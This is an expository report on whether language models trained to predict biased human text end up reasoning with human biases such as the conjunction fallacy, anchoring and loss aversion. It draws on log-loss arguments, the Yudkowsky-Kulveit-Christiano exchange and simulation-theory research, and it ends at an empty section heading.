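# Must a Predictor of Biased Human Text Reason in Biased Ways?

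## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from enormous collections of writing, most of it by people. People misjudge probabilities, are swayed by numbers they have just heard, and dislike losing money more than they enjoy winning it. These errors follow regular patterns that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s. Any regularity in a text helps to predict it, so a program that predicts human writing well must have learned something about human error. The question is whether it has learned to make the same errors or only to predict when people will make them.

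### From predictor to assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, build an assistant in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, news article or forum thread, and predicts the next word. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next word a higher probability. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

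The penalty that drives the adjustment is usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. It is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of that word, large if the model thought the word very unlikely, and infinite if the model gave it zero probability. Over many documents, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. The formula does not measure truth, so a false sentence that people often write counts as a good prediction. Truth still matters indirectly, because much of what people write depends on how things are. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has some grasp of multiplication.

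A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if developers give it a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and have it continue the assistant's lines. In post-training, developers use example dialogues and rewards to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. This is the first stage that rewards accuracy directly. When a finished assistant answers a trick question correctly, either pretraining or post-training may be responsible.

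### Three biases and the norms they break

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm of logic, probability or consistent choice. Unlike random errors, a bias shifts many people's judgements in the same direction, so someone who knows about it can predict the result.

The best-known demonstration concerns a fictional woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates that she is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent picked the feminist bank teller. Because every feminist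 bank teller is a bank teller, this answer violates the conjunction rule of probability theory, which states that two things cannot be more probable together than either one is alone. The error is called the conjunction fallacy.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answers correct. To test this, the researchers had 119 other students rate each statement on its own nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read the words that way. Eighty-two percent still rated the conjunction higher. Other changes lowered the error rate. When students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56 percent erred. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used the rating scale, 36 percent erred. When the researchers dropped the personality sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost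 nobody made the error.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Anchoring violates the norm that a number with no bearing on a quantity should not change anyone's estimate of it. A single answer cannot reveal this bias, because a guess of 25 is equally accurate whatever the wheel showed. In people or in a machine, the bias can be detected only by comparing estimates made after different starting numbers.

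Loss aversion is harder to call a mistake. It means that "losses loom larger than gains" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992, *Advances in Prospect Theory*). *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), describes a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. Few people take it, although on average it pays $25. He then restates the offer in terms of total wealth, as a choice between owning what you own now and an even chance of owning $100 less or $150 more. In informal trials, people mildly preferred the gamble. A person who dislikes losing $100 hasn't made a factual error, but choosing differently when the same choice is described differently violates the norm of invariance.

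Estimates of the strength of loss aversion vary. The usual figure, that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, comes from a study of 25 graduate students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 papers and put the average between 1.8 and 2.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports experiments, some with small stakes, that found no loss aversion.

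That encyclopedia entry also records a deeper dispute, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that Kahneman and Tversky wrongly treat every bias as an error, when some biases serve people well in the environments they live in. Kahneman and Tversky thought the disagreement was about words. The rest of this report doesn't depend on who is right, but anyone who calls a model biased or unbiased needs to say by which norm, because a model could follow the conjunction rule and still treat losses as most people do.

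### What "the predictor is biased" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and arguments about language models often slide from one to another.

The claim that a model reasons in biased ways can be about its output, meaning that the text it produces, or rates as likely, contains biased answers. Suppose a base model reads a transcript of the Linda experiment that breaks off just before a student replies. If 85 of every 100 such students say Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and nothing in the transcript indicates how this student will answer, the model minimizes its expected log loss by assigning that answer a probability of 85 percent. Predicting such text accurately is therefore enough to make a model's output biased in this sense.

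The claim that a model reasons in biased ways can also be about process, meaning that something inside the model works as the bias works in people. Kahneman proposes that the bias works in people by attribute substitution. Faced with a hard question (how probable is it that she is a certain sort of person?), people answer an easier one that comes to mind at once (how much does she resemble that sort of person?) and do not notice the swap. A model would share the process if, between reading the question and answering it, it computed resemblance and used the result as a probability.

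Finally, the claim can be about the system's own conclusions. On this reading, the model is biased if it rates Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller when it can draw on everything it has learned about the world, and if it would advise or bet accordingly.

Biased output does not require biased conclusions, and the Linda problem itself shows why. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketch so that it would fit a feminist and not a bank teller. They expected people who saw the statements in separate groups to rate the conjunction as the more probable. They were right, and they did not believe it themselves. Anyone who has read their paper can now do better and write down "feminist bank teller, 85 percent" as a forecast of what undergraduates will say, while holding that the answer is wrong. The forecast contains the error and the forecaster's view of Linda does not.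 (Their foresight had limits, incidentally. They also expected that students who saw both statements side by side would notice the overlap and apply the rule, and were surprised when most did not. They had credited their subjects with too much of their own logic.)

The biased process can also be present when the output is correct. On Kahneman's account, people trained in statistics still feel the pull of resemblance, but they can override it when something reminds them of the rule. The graduate students who answered the Linda problem correctly may have felt that pull as strongly as anyone.

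An answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the process that produced it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical defence of taking the mental capacities of language models seriously, nevertheless takes evidence that models replicate human biases to suggest that they use "at least functionally similar heuristics". They might, but a model could also produce the human answer from a learned rule about what people say when they meet a vivid description, without substituting resemblance for probability. Psychologists studying humans went beyond counting errors. They asked one group to rank eight statements about Linda by resemblance and another to rank them by probability, and the two average rankings correlated at .99. The case for a shared process in models needs comparable evidence of the intermediate step, not just the final answer.

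### Modelling a bias and adopting one

In this report, modeling a bias means representing how a biased person would answer in order to predict the answer. Adopting a bias means letting it shape the answers one gives when not portraying a biased person. The second definition excludes such portrayals because a language model can write in the voice of many characters, and a character's mistakes need not be the model's.

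A system that models the conjunction fallacy should be able to predict when people will commit it. It should forecast a high error rate for untrained students given a vivid sketch, a lower rate for students choosing a bet, a still lower rate for graduates who have taken statistics courses, and a rate close to zero when there is no sketch. A system that had only stored the sentence "people get the Linda problem wrong" would give much the same forecast every time.

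A tester can detect adoption by asking the system a question directly, without asking about other people or giving it a character to play, and varying something that should not affect the answer. For anchoring, the tester mentions a random number and checks whether the system's estimate moves towards it. For loss aversion, the tester describes the same gamble first in terms of gains and losses and then in terms of total wealth, and compares the system's choices.

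Both tests need material the model has not already seen. The Linda problem is among the most discussed items in psychology, and a model's training data may include it, with the answer, thousands of times. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) addresses this with what it calls an "unpuzzle". It keeps the description of Linda but adds that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. A model that replies "bank teller", even though the description gives the answer, is recalling the solution to the famous version. Its success on that version would then be little evidence of how it handles probability.

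A person can describe a bias exactly and still have it. Kahneman recalls that his first paper with Tversky was about statistical errors they found in their colleagues and themselves, all of whom knew the relevant principles well. Proof that a model can predict human errors therefore does not show whether it makes them.

### Two intuitions

Many people's first reaction to the question is that the model learned from us, so it must think like us. One reason to believe this is that a base model learns mainly from human writing, and the most efficient way to predict a process may be to run something like it. The behaviour of finished assistants also fits this view. Marks and colleagues, who work with these systems daily, call them "shockingly human-like" and note that they often appear to express frustration when a task goes badly, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

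The opposite reaction is that one can predict a mistake without making it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-safety writer Yudkowsky (2023) says that the models are "being trained to *predict* human error", which is a different task from making errors, just as an actress can portray someone's errors correctly without being error-prone herself. Everyday experience supports this too, since teachers know which sums a class will get wrong and casino designers understand gamblers well.

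These two reactions conflict less than they appear to. The intuition about foresight is strongest when applied to conclusions, because it explains how a system could write down human errors without believing them. The intuition about origins is strongest when applied to process, since we learn little about how a system predicts from knowing that it predicts well. Someone could accept both and hold that a model runs something like the human heuristic when it needs to predict a person, but doesn't use the result when it gives its own answer. Whether real models work this way is an empirical question.

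### When the errors go away

The question matters in practice because newer models do lose some of the biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic experimental questions to older and newer, smaller and larger models from four families. The models date from around 2023 and 2024, several generations ago. On ten questions about beliefs, the category that includes the conjunction fallacy, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On six questions about preferences, the trend was toward more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the later Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

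More capable models do not appear to be simply drifting away from human judgement, since only their answers to questions of belief became less human. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models have enough data and computing power to find the statistically correct answers to these questions, while post-training on human feedback makes their preferences more like people's. They did not test either idea.

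Their scoring also shows how easily the word "human" can mislead. They sort each answer as rational, human-like or neither, and "human-like" means the irrational answer that most people gave. But 15 percent of the undergraduates given the Linda problem chose correctly, as did most of the graduates who had taken statistics courses, and textbooks explain the right answer at length. A model that gets the problem right might have worked it out, or it might be reproducing what careful people write. The score is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a model that stops showing human biases has stopped imitating humans. That would take evidence about where the correct answers come from, and about whether the model can still predict the wrong ones when asked what people would say.

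## Does the training objective reward being biased?

Pre-training adjusts a base model only to lower its log loss on human text, so being biased can help the model at this stage only by improving its predictions. In April 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a system trained to predict human text, including its mistakes, would probably not think the way people do. The post drew objections, some from people who agreed with most of it.

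### Text as a trace of what produced it

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He asks whether this task stops getting harder at the level of the cleverest person who ever wrote there. One commenter had heard skilled Google engineers say that it must, since the people who wrote the internet had human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky thinks there is no such ceiling, because text carries information about whatever produced it. He credits the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called text the shadow of causal processes that a good predictor must learn to predict. For example, the results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment came out. The scientist wrote it after seeing the result, but a predictor has to anticipate the result from the earlier pages.

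Human minds also leave traces, including when they go wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an outside mind that knows you well enough to predict your errors. You make an error without trying, but the outside mind has to work out which one you will make. His actress is this outside mind playing you on stage. She guesses which errors you would make and makes them on purpose, so a correct guess gives the audience no reason to think she is as error-prone as you are.

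Invented words are an extreme case of the asymmetry between producing words and predicting them. Someone asked to make up random words can easily say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." A listener who had heard the first three words would need to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker to give "mongo" a 20 percent chance of coming next.

Yudkowsky claims that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, and that portraying an error correctly does not show that the performer is prone to it. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and different from it, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. The two claims could be true even if this conclusion is false.

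### What log loss asks for

Suppose that a share q of writers give answer A at some point in a text, the rest give answer B, and the model assigns A a probability of p. Its expected log loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats and its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is negative when p is below q, positive when p is above q, and zero only when the two are equal, so the model does best by forecasting exactly the share of people who give the answer. The loss at that point equals the entropy of the answers, a measure of how much they vary, and is usually above zero. No predictor with the same information can get below it, and any loss above the entropy comes from a wrong forecast.

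Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the best expected score. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why this property carries over from single words to whole texts. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The log loss for the text is therefore the sum of the log losses for its words, and the expected sum is lowest only when the model's probabilities for each next word match the true ones.

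Real base models don't reach this minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also show that a looser kind of accuracy is easier to achieve. If the texts to which a model assigns fairly high probability turn up less often than those probabilities imply, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower the log loss, so training has not yet reached a local minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this crude correction should end up with probabilities that are right on average.

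Being right on average is a modest achievement, though. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly frequency of rain every morning manages it too.

### Three forecasts about Linda

The Linda example shows what log loss rewards when people are biased. In a body of text, 85 percent of the writers commit the conjunction fallacy about Linda, and nothing indicates whether a given writer will. Three predictors forecast each writer's answer. The first is calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives the fallacy matches the real frequency. The second follows the conjunction rule and predicts that nearly everyone else will too. The third commits the fallacy and predicts that nearly everyone else will do the same.

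| Predictor | Probability it gives to the fallacious answer | Loss if the writer gives that answer | Loss if the writer answers correctly | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| Expects people to be rational | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Commits the fallacy and projects it | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.70 |

The expected loss weights the two possible losses by 0.85 and 0.15. Both predictors that project their own reasoning onto others have a higher expected loss than the calibrated one. The biased predictor does even worse than someone who knows nothing about people and gives each answer a probability of one half, for an expected loss of 0.69.

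However, when each predictor projects its own reasoning onto people, the one that reasons correctly about Linda has more than three times the loss of the one that reasons badly. If a system could predict people only by assuming that they think as it does, log loss would favour the system with the common bias. Training would also do little to correct a slight overestimate of how common that bias is. A predictor that gives the fallacy a probability of 0.90 has an average loss of 0.43 nats, about 0.01 more than the best possible forecast.

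The ranking of the predictors depends on who is writing. On answers from a group like Tversky and Kahneman's statistically trained graduates, of whom 36 percent erred, the predictor that forecasts rational answers has an average loss of 1.11 nats and the one that projects the fallacy has 2.95, while a calibrated forecast of 0.36 has 0.65. If undergraduates and graduates are mixed in equal numbers, a predictor that cannot distinguish them does best by forecasting about 0.6 for everyone, with an average loss of 0.67. A predictor that can use the surrounding text to distinguish them has an average loss of 0.54. Log loss therefore rewards predicting who makes the error and when, which no fixed bias can do.

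After post-training, real models make something like the mistake of expecting people to be more rational than they are. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation and in repeated matrix games, where two players repeatedly choose moves against each other. In these multi-round games, the base models were the better predictors by nearly ten to one. The result reversed for one-shot textbook games and for choices between lotteries, where people more often do what theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training makes models' forecasts closer to what people ought to do. The pattern fits that reading, since a forecaster who expects sensible play makes small errors when people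 play sensibly and large ones when they start to retaliate.

None of the losses in the Linda example depends on what a predictor would itself conclude about Linda. Minimizing log loss requires a forecast of 0.85, but a system could arrive at that number in different ways. It could remember how often people give each answer. It could judge how much Linda resembles a feminist, as the students did, and then adjust for the minority who resist the popular answer. Or it could apply the conjunction rule, see that the popular answer is wrong, and recall that most people miss this. All of these systems would have the same loss of 0.42.

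Systems that predict some texts equally well would not do so on every text. A system that has only a stored number cannot use it when a writer invents a new character and a new pair of jobs, so training on varied text favours mechanisms that carry over to unfamiliar cases. Which of those mechanisms a model learns depends partly on its limited capacity and on which existing mechanisms it can reuse.

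### Can predicting a text be harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer can produce each line quickly by picking two primes and multiplying them. A predictor that has seen only the product must factor it to know what follows, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer.

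*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) contains a short proof that a program can efficiently generate whole documents of this kind, but any program that could efficiently supply the next symbol could also factor large numbers, because one could give it the words "The prime factors of" and a number and let it finish. The proof assumes only that factoring is hard. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) generalizes the point. A program can expand a short random seed into a long string that looks random, and someone who sees the first half of the string but not the seed cannot work out the rest.

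In both cases the difficulty comes from the order of information. The writer already had the primes or the seed, which the reader sees late or never. Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, observed that ordinary texts often create the same difficulty by describing an outcome before the events that led to it.

Yudkowsky contrasts predictors with imitators, which only have to produce text that passes for human and so can choose easy things to write. The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that an imitator loses this freedom if it has to continue a text that someone else began. If that text gives a product and the factors come next, the imitator must find them, as a predictor must, or a competent judge will notice. He thought the imitator's task was then even harder than the predictor's. The difficulty comes from having to continue a text that the system did not choose.

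*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) also provides evidence from ordinary prose. Sixty people read random passages from the web and guessed each next token, which is a word or word fragment. They were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3, the strongest model tested, was right 56 percent of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, tiny even then, beat every participant. Practice did not help much, since seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26 and 32 percent. Part of the gap came from the odd fragments into which models divide text, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, which estimated the quality of people's probabilities rather than just their best guesses, people again did worse than small models.

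So predicting human text well takes more than ordinary human ability, and log loss continues to reward improvement beyond that level. It is much less clear what a given model has learned along the way. Christiano compares the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the time hasn't broken it, and the difficulty of the game is no reason to admire that player. GPT-4 was likewise nowhere near perfect prediction, so we can infer little about how it worked from the difficulty of predicting perfectly.

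The extra ability needed to predict human bias is fairly ordinary. A predictor must know who makes errors and when, and it may also need to know the correct answer, because some of the writers are statisticians, who are more likely to give it.

### What the actress can prove

The claim about portrayal is correct as a matter of logic. To play a student from the Linda experiment, a model can draw an answer at random from its forecast of the students' answers. A calibrated model will then commit the fallacy about 85% of the time, regardless of how it made the forecast.

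Predicting biased text well doesn't show that the predictor is unbiased either, just as some actresses share the faults of the characters they play well. The derivation of log loss doesn't imply that the predictor itself reasons clearly. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that good prediction shows this, but readers can easily get that impression.

The comparison also takes for granted that there is an offstage. An actress goes home after the show, and a friend can ask her what she really thinks about Linda. During pre-training, every question a base model meets is part of a document, and the right continuation is whatever its author wrote next. No training example is marked as a request for the model's own opinion. The log loss therefore neither rewards nor punishes a private conclusion about Linda unless that conclusion affects a forecast. (According to the simulator view, a base model may have no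 opinions apart from those of the characters it runs.)

A model can make errors of its own, without portraying a mistaken writer. Kalai and colleagues show that log loss leads base models to make errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. They expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once. The model has no pattern from which to infer the birthdays it has not retained, so it spreads its probability over plausible dates, most of which are false. To show that a model is reproducing human bias, a tester therefore needs mistakes that skew in the same direction as human mistakes, in the conditions where people make them.

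### Does a different task produce a different way of thinking?

Most of the dispute concerns Yudkowsky's conclusion that GPTs would probably not think as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI-alignment researcher, objected that this does not follow from comparing how difficult the tasks are. He argued that part of what human brains do is minimise errors in predicting sensory input. Without limits on resources, he said, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, since both would require understanding everything that can be understood about the observable universe. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs particle, which required the friend's brain to have a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions, as recorded by a complicated set of detectors.

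If Kulveit is right about brains, people are a counterexample, because they also learn from a prediction task with no upper limit on its difficulty, and they think like humans. The difference between people and GPTs would then have to come from something else, and Kulveit attributes it to the data each tries to predict, their architecture and the limits on their resources. Both face the problem of how to spend limited computation to reduce prediction error, which he calls cognitive economy. Depending on the limits, the solution that uses the least computation may resemble human thought, or a system may use a very inhuman method to predict what a human would say.

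Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting people who thought that a system trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the text. By "harder than being an actual human" he meant that being an actual human is not enough to do what GPTs are trained to do. He agreed that it would be false to say that predicting text is harder in principle than every task a human brain could be seen as performing. Kulveit accepted this rebuttal but still objected to the reasoning. Another participant defended the post, saying its point is that training still pushes a model to become more capable once it has reached human level.

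That defence works for the question of a ceiling, but not for the sentence about how GPTs think, which is the one that matters for bias. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the post a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a safe claim when challenged and then returning to a bolder one. The safe claim is that GPTs are trained on a prediction task. The bolder one, made in the title and the last line, is that GPTs *are* predictors and not imitators. The reviewer also asked why difficulty was relevant, when a different task would be enough to argue for different thinking. Both criticisms seem fair. A training task describes what an optimiser rewarded, and how the resulting system does the work is a separate question.

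Scott Alexander makes the same distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, to argue against people who say that language models merely predict words and so cannot really think. He points out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. He also cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that, to predict line breaks, Claude tracks its position in a line with helical curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare quantities. Nobody could have predicted this from the formula for log loss. Alexander suspects that human brains contain equally strange mechanisms, and that at a more abstract level both humans and AIs do what looks like normal thinking. By the same argument, Yudkowsky can't infer from the training objective that models think differently from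 humans.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are best thought of as predictors, and he expected them to think in ways very unlike humans. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *via* predicting it. One could test this by asking a model to forecast how a news story will end, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the predicted reasoning ends in a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from having copied useful steps that humans take.

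A model that reaches its answers through human reasoning steps may pick up biases by copying the bad steps along with the good ones. Kalai and colleagues report a small case in which written steps help. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. This is imperfect evidence that models copy human steps, because developers trained R1 to reason with rewards as well as by prediction, and rewards can teach useful steps that no human text supplied.

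The best support for Yudkowsky's conclusion comes from research on reading. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists can compare a model's probabilities with the time readers spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that among earlier models, those that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better, but that in studies from about 2022 onwards, the better next-word predictors matched human readers less well.

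Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Such a model assigns a higher probability than most readers would to Tupelo as Elvis Presley's birthplace. It can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier without its memory of the word fading. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but the models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty, possibly because the models can keep several readings of a sentence open at once. When researchers restrict a model's access to earlier words, its probabilities generally predict human reading times better.

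These results show that better prediction can take a model further from human processing. However, they concern how people read, while log loss measures how well a model predicts what people write. A reader's difficulty with a sentence doesn't appear in the text, so a model gains nothing in training by having the same difficulty. A writer who commits the conjunction fallacy, however, puts the wrong answer into the text, and a model that doesn't predict it has a higher loss. Log loss therefore rewards predicting such errors but doesn't specify how to do it. Kulveit guessed that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it.

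## Must a mind run a biased process to predict one?

Kulveit guesses that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to emulate the process behind it. This resembles one side of a debate that philosophers and psychologists have had since 1986 about how people work out what someone else will think or do. Some hold that we use our own minds as a model of the other person's, and others that we apply general knowledge about how minds work. If we always used our own minds as the model, predicting a biased person would mean running the bias ourselves.

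### Running a mind or knowing about minds

An engineer can predict how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed by working it out from aerodynamic theory or by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel. Stich and Nichols (1992) use this comparison in *Folk Psychology* to introduce the two accounts. The engineer who uses the wind tunnel needs a little theory to decide what the model should have in common with the plane, but doesn't need to know why the plane behaves as it does.

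Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman took up in 1989, holds that you predict other people by using your own mind as a model of theirs. To predict a chess opponent's move, you pretend to have her beliefs and aims and run them through the system that normally turns your own beliefs and desires into decisions. You then treat the resulting decision as a forecast of her move instead of acting on it. This requires the ability to make decisions, but no knowledge of how people make them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) puts it, "we just do the ticking for them" instead of storing information about what makes people tick.

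Theory-theory holds that people predict what others will do by using a large store of generalisations about minds, most of which they couldn't put into words. One might be that people usually decide to do what they believe will get them what they want. If I know that you want a newspaper and believe the corner shop sells them, I infer that you will go there. Some theory-theorists think children build up this store the way scientists build theories, while others think much of it is innate.

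The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a gale, how I imagine swaying depends on what I know about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to have your beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that I am much more like you than like a bridge, so a process in me can run parallel to one in you without my knowing how either works. The reply seems right about people, but it makes simulation depend on a similarity between the predictor and the person predicted, which two humans have from the start and a computer program would have to acquire.

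### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols argue that if people predict others by running their own decision-making, their predictions should include any quirk they share with those others, known or unknown. In the same way, a scale model in a wind tunnel will stall where the real plane stalls, even if nobody expected it to. If people predict from a theory instead, they will miss any quirk the theory leaves out. We can therefore test the two accounts by finding a bias that most people have but few know about, and checking whether people foresee it in others.

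Their main example is an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold $1 tickets for an office football pool. She handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose one. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had been handed one asked for $1.96 on average, and people who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the set-up to several large undergraduate classes and asked the students what they would do. Almost none of them predicted the difference.

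Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students had fed their simulations the wrong inputs. Langer's subjects each knew only one condition and had held their tickets for days, whereas the students heard about both conditions within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols accepted this and helped to run a better test. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* describes how thirty people either received a ticket for a $30 lottery or chose one of three, spent about five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical, and then named a price for the ticket. The average price was $1.60 without a choice and $6.29 with one. Another 77 people watched a video of someone doing one version of the procedure and predicted his price. Their guesses averaged $9.37 for the man without a choice and $7.82 for the man with one, or $3.47 and $4.62 after all guesses above $15 were removed. Neither difference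 between the guesses was statistically significant.

The same observers also predicted which sentences the man would call grammatical, and they were right 84 percent of the time. Nichols and colleagues find it quite plausible that people predict grammar judgements by consulting their own sense of grammar, so the observers may have simulated successfully in this task but failed to foresee the bias in the other. Their guesses in the bias task varied widely, and the trimmed averages differed in the right direction by $1.15, so they may have had some inkling of the effect, which was actually $4.69.

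Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, adds that people usually err by expecting others to be more logical than they are, whereas a slightly faulty simulation should err in all directions. (Post-trained language models erred in the same direction as people in the games that Shapira and colleagues studied.) People can also expect others to be more biased than they are. In a study by Kruger and Gilovich that Saxe describes, husbands and wives rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, then predicted each other's ratings. They tended to claim as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. Yet each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad, and students who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly. A belief that people are self-serving could easily have led them to predict this bias, but it is hard to see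 how running a process they shared with the spouses could have, since the spouses did not show it.

### Predicting what a mug will be worth

A defender of simulation can always say that the predictor's mind differs from the target's. The endowment effect allows a test that avoids this objection, because people can try to predict their own behavior a few minutes ahead. The effect is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Its main cause is probably loss aversion, since owners experience selling as a loss and buyers experience the purchase as a gain.

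Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, showed classes at two universities a mug with the university's logo. About half the students imagined owning the mug and marked whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 sums from 25 cents to $10. Then everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. In a second experiment, with 106 executive-education students, one group stated selling prices before a coin toss that gave each of them an even chance of winning a mug, knowing they would be held to their price if they won. Other students made their choices after a toss had settled whether they had a mug.

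Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, studied predictions about other people. They gave mugs to 31 of 61 Cornell students. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept and guessed the most an average buyer would pay. Buyers stated the most they would pay and guessed the least an average owner would accept.

| Who predicted | What they predicted | Average prediction | Average actual price |
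|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon students without a mug | Their own selling price | $3.73 | $5.40 |
| Pittsburgh evening students without a mug | Their own selling price | $3.27 | $4.56 |
| Executives with an even chance of a mug | Their own selling price | $4.16 | $5.96 (a separate group of owners) |
| Cornell buyers | An average owner's selling price | $4.06 | $5.40 |
| Cornell owners | An average buyer's offer | $2.93 | $1.56 |

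Loewenstein and Adler measured how much of the effect the executives had missed. Those who knew they had no mug valued one at $4.05, while owners valued theirs at $5.96, so owning a mug added $1.91. Before they received the mugs, the owners had predicted a value of only $4.16. That was $1.80 too low, so they failed to predict 94 percent of the effect.

This seems to strongly favour theory-theory, on which people fail to predict the endowment effect because it isn't among their generalisations, but other results from Van Boven and colleagues fit that account less well. Some of their students had attended a lecture on the endowment effect that used a mug experiment just like the one they then took part in. These students misjudged the other side's price by $1.54 on average, compared with $1.17 for students without the lecture, a difference that was not significant. If stored information drives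 such predictions, the lecture should have improved them, though the researchers didn't check what the students remembered of it. In a second study, a $2 reward for accuracy made no reliable difference either. In both studies, people who valued the mug more also guessed a higher price for the other side, as one would expect if they started from their own feelings.

People seem to fall back on a theory when a prediction fails. When Van Boven and colleagues had students bid for mugs on behalf of an imaginary buyer, most bids were too low for the owners to accept. In one such study, people whose deals had failed rated the other side's greed as a more likely explanation than the endowment effect (5.34 versus 4.17 on a seven-point scale).

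### What simulationists can say

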